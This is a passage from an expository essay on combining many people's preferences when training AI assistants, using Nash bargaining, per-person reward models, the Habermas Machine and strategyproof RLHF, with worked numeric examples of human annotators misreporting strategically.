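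The test used 24 simulated parties in three groups of eight. Half the parties gave between 150 and 3,000 comparisons each, and the other half gave twice as many. The method got closer to the best possible Nash welfare than either separate models for each party or a pooled model, and the pooled model still fell short of the best possible welfare when given more data. The simulated parties had reward functions of exactly the form that the method assumes. Even the smallest amount of data was more than twice what the median annotator in Community Alignment supplied.

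Park and colleagues also fit a reward function for each person from labeled comparisons, then combine the functions with a family of welfare rules that satisfy six axioms. They prove how much data this needs. In a second approach, each person states a probability for every answer instead of choosing one. If the probabilities follow the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options, combining the probabilities is equivalent to combining rewards. The first person in the example would put about 98% on X, 1.8% on Y and 0.1% on Z. A single response reveals how strong the person's preferences are, but only if the person can distinguish such small probabilities. Adding a constant to all of a person's rewards doesn't change the probabilities, so bargaining would still require D to be among the answers.

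The two systems tested most thoroughly with real people look for statements that a group can agree on. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes the first. The researchers asked people to rate their agreement with statements on a seven-point scale and converted the ratings into pairwise comparisons. They trained a reward model to predict how much each member of a group would like a new statement, and used a welfare function to choose among candidates. They assumed that the predicted utilities were cardinal and comparable between people, which is more than Nash bargaining requires.

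Participants preferred the chosen statements to those of an ordinary prompted language model more than 70% of the time, and to the best opinion written by a person more than 65% of the time. When the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, those members were more likely to disagree with the result, so individual input mattered. The utilitarian, Nash and max-min rules did not give reliably different results. This may be because the best statements were acceptable to everyone, or because the reward model predicted similar utilities for all members. If both people in the example had utilities of 6.5, 6 and 6, all three rules would choose X.

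The second system, the Habermas Machine, uses only predicted rankings. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) asked small groups, typically of five people, to write their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model wrote many candidate statements, and a personalized reward model predicted how each member would rank them. The researchers then selected a winner with a voting rule that keeps nearly identical statements from splitting the vote.

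The members then ranked a set of statements themselves, and the same voting rule determined the winner. They criticized it in writing, the system produced revised versions, and they ranked those too. In three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised winner to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. In a separate test with 75 groups, they preferred the machine's statement to one by a trained human mediator 56% of the time. Outside raters judged that the machine's statements captured the majority's view better than the human-written ones, but found no difference in whether the statements included the minority's view. The 56% reflects the whole system, including the quality of its writing, so it is not direct evidence that the predicted rankings were accurate.

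A Nash solution can also arise without anyone computing it. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a model that is repeatedly retrained on its own selected outputs. Each selection uses one reward function with probability $q$ and another with probability $1-q$. Suppose the two functions favor completely separate kinds of output, and each gives the same reward to all outputs of its favored kind. The share $a$ of the first kind then settles at $q$, which is a weighted Nash solution because $a^q(1-a)^{1-q}$ is largest at $a=q$. The analysis assumes both reward functions are known, so it doesn't address errors in learning them.

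### Answers chosen to win the bargain

People who know that their choices set their bargaining position have a reason to answer strategically. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes a standard measure of this incentive called regret, the most a person could gain by misreporting while everyone else's reports stay the same. In the example, the first person can claim that Y is worth only 4. The products for X, Y and Z become 30, 24 and 27, so X wins and the first person gets 10 instead of 6, a regret of 4. The second person can claim that X is worth 1 and Y is worth 4, which makes Z win and gives a regret of 3. If both claim that only their favorite is better than disagreement, no outcome is acceptable to both and each gets 0.

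When a developer infers utilities from choices, misreporting can take very little effort. Suppose the utilities are in units of choice noise. An honest first person would choose D over Y about once in 400 comparisons. Choosing D twice in 100 comparisons instead lowers the estimated gain from Y from 6 to 3.9. If the developer has measured the difference between X and Y correctly and adds it to find the gain from X, that estimate falls from 10 to 7.9. The products are now 23.7 for X and 23.4 for Y, so X wins. An honest person would choose D at least twice in 100 comparisons about 3% of the time, so the developer can't be sure that the answers were strategic.

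Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study methods that learn a reward function for each annotator and then choose one policy. A method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting their preferences. They prove that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor the utilitarian version of Zhong and colleagues' method is strategyproof. In the worst case, a single annotator can make the utilitarian version choose a policy with almost zero average utility, although one with high average utility is available. In their construction, this annotator exaggerates a preference about a feature that actually matters to nobody.

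With $k$ annotators, any fully strategyproof method can end up with only $1/k$ of the best possible average utility. This follows from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result on voting. A strategyproof method must either always follow the same person or always choose between the same two outcomes, even if everyone else prefers something different.

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for a method that makes misreporting nearly useless. It combines people's weights on each feature by taking the median, with an allowance for estimation error. If three people's weights on detail are 1, 2 and 5, the average is 2.7 and the median is 2. If the third person exaggerates the 5 to 50, the average jumps to 17.7 but the median is still 2. The gain from misreporting shrinks as each person makes more comparisons, provided that the comparisons cover all features well. The guarantee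 assumes that developers can adjust the average level of each feature independently of the others. The bound on lost utility shrinks as more people join only if the number of comparisons per person grows faster than the square of the number of people. The method is designed for average utility, so it would not produce a Nash solution even with honest answers.

Park and colleagues take the other common approach and charge each person based on their report, as some auctions do, so that honesty is the best strategy. This requires people to trade off money, or whatever else they are charged, against the assistant's behavior at a known rate. Kleine Buening and colleagues think such payments are often impractical.

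### Confidence bounds, ordinal rules and confirmation

Zhong and colleagues use the worst case within a confidence set, which protects against choosing an outcome that looks good only because of a lucky estimate. In bargaining, this can also give the better deal to the person with less reliable data, which rewards people for answering few questions. Suppose the developer knows the second person's utilities exactly, but the first person's only to within 2.5. Subtracting 2.5 from each of the first person's gains gives the same products as the third row of the table, so X wins and the first person gets the better deal. If both people have the same margin of 1, the products are 18, 25 and 16, and Y still wins.

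A developer can also use confidence bounds to check whether an error in a disagreement value would change the choice. If only one value is wrong, Y remains the Nash solution as long as the first person's value is between −3 and 2, or the second person's is between −1.5 and 3. If the confidence intervals fit inside these ranges, this source of error doesn't change the choice. If they don't, the developer knows which person to ask more questions. Neither use of confidence bounds helps against strategic answers, because more data of the same kind would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

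Ordinal rules use only each person's order of preference, so they avoid errors in scale, zero point and ratios. Held-out accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, measures how well the model predicts that order. But in the example the first person ranks the outcomes X, Y, Z and the second ranks them Z, Y, X, so majority votes and the Borda count both leave all three tied. The rankings would be the same if Y were worth 3.5 to each person instead of 6, even though Y would then be a poor compromise, with a product of 12.25. People can also sometimes gain by misreporting their rankings, though exaggeration can backfire. If the first person falsely ranks Y last, the Borda count selects Z, that person's least favorite.

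Some methods that don't use scores are still not purely ordinal. One example is Nash learning from human feedback, which Halpern and colleagues cover in their survey. Zhong and colleagues' second method is similar but keeps a separate table of choice probabilities for each party. It averages the tables and looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average. Zhong and colleagues note that this policy coincides with the utilitarian choice when there are two parties who follow Bradley–Terry models. In the example, the policy is X, but it changes to Z if the second person's choices become three times as consistent. The method therefore depends on differences in choice noise between people, even though it doesn't need a reward function.

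The third safeguard is to ask people whether they agree with what the model inferred. The simplest check is to ask each person whether they prefer the proposed outcome to D, which would reveal a gain with the wrong sign. Checking the ratios is harder. If the topics matter equally and their utilities add up, the first person's utilities imply that Y on every topic is worth as much as X on six topics out of ten and D on the other four. A developer could ask people to choose between such packages, adjusting the proportions until each person is indifferent.

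People may confirm a wrong inference, just as the annotators in *Aligning to Illusions* overlooked swapped preferences. They may also misreport again if they know that their confirmation affects the bargain.

The Habermas Machine relies less on inferred preferences because it uses them only to make a shortlist of statements, which the group's members then rank themselves. If the reward model is wrong, a good statement may never reach the group, but the group can still reject a bad one. This works for groups of five, but in a bargain among millions, only a random sample could review the shortlist, and everyone else's position would still depend on the fitted reward functions.
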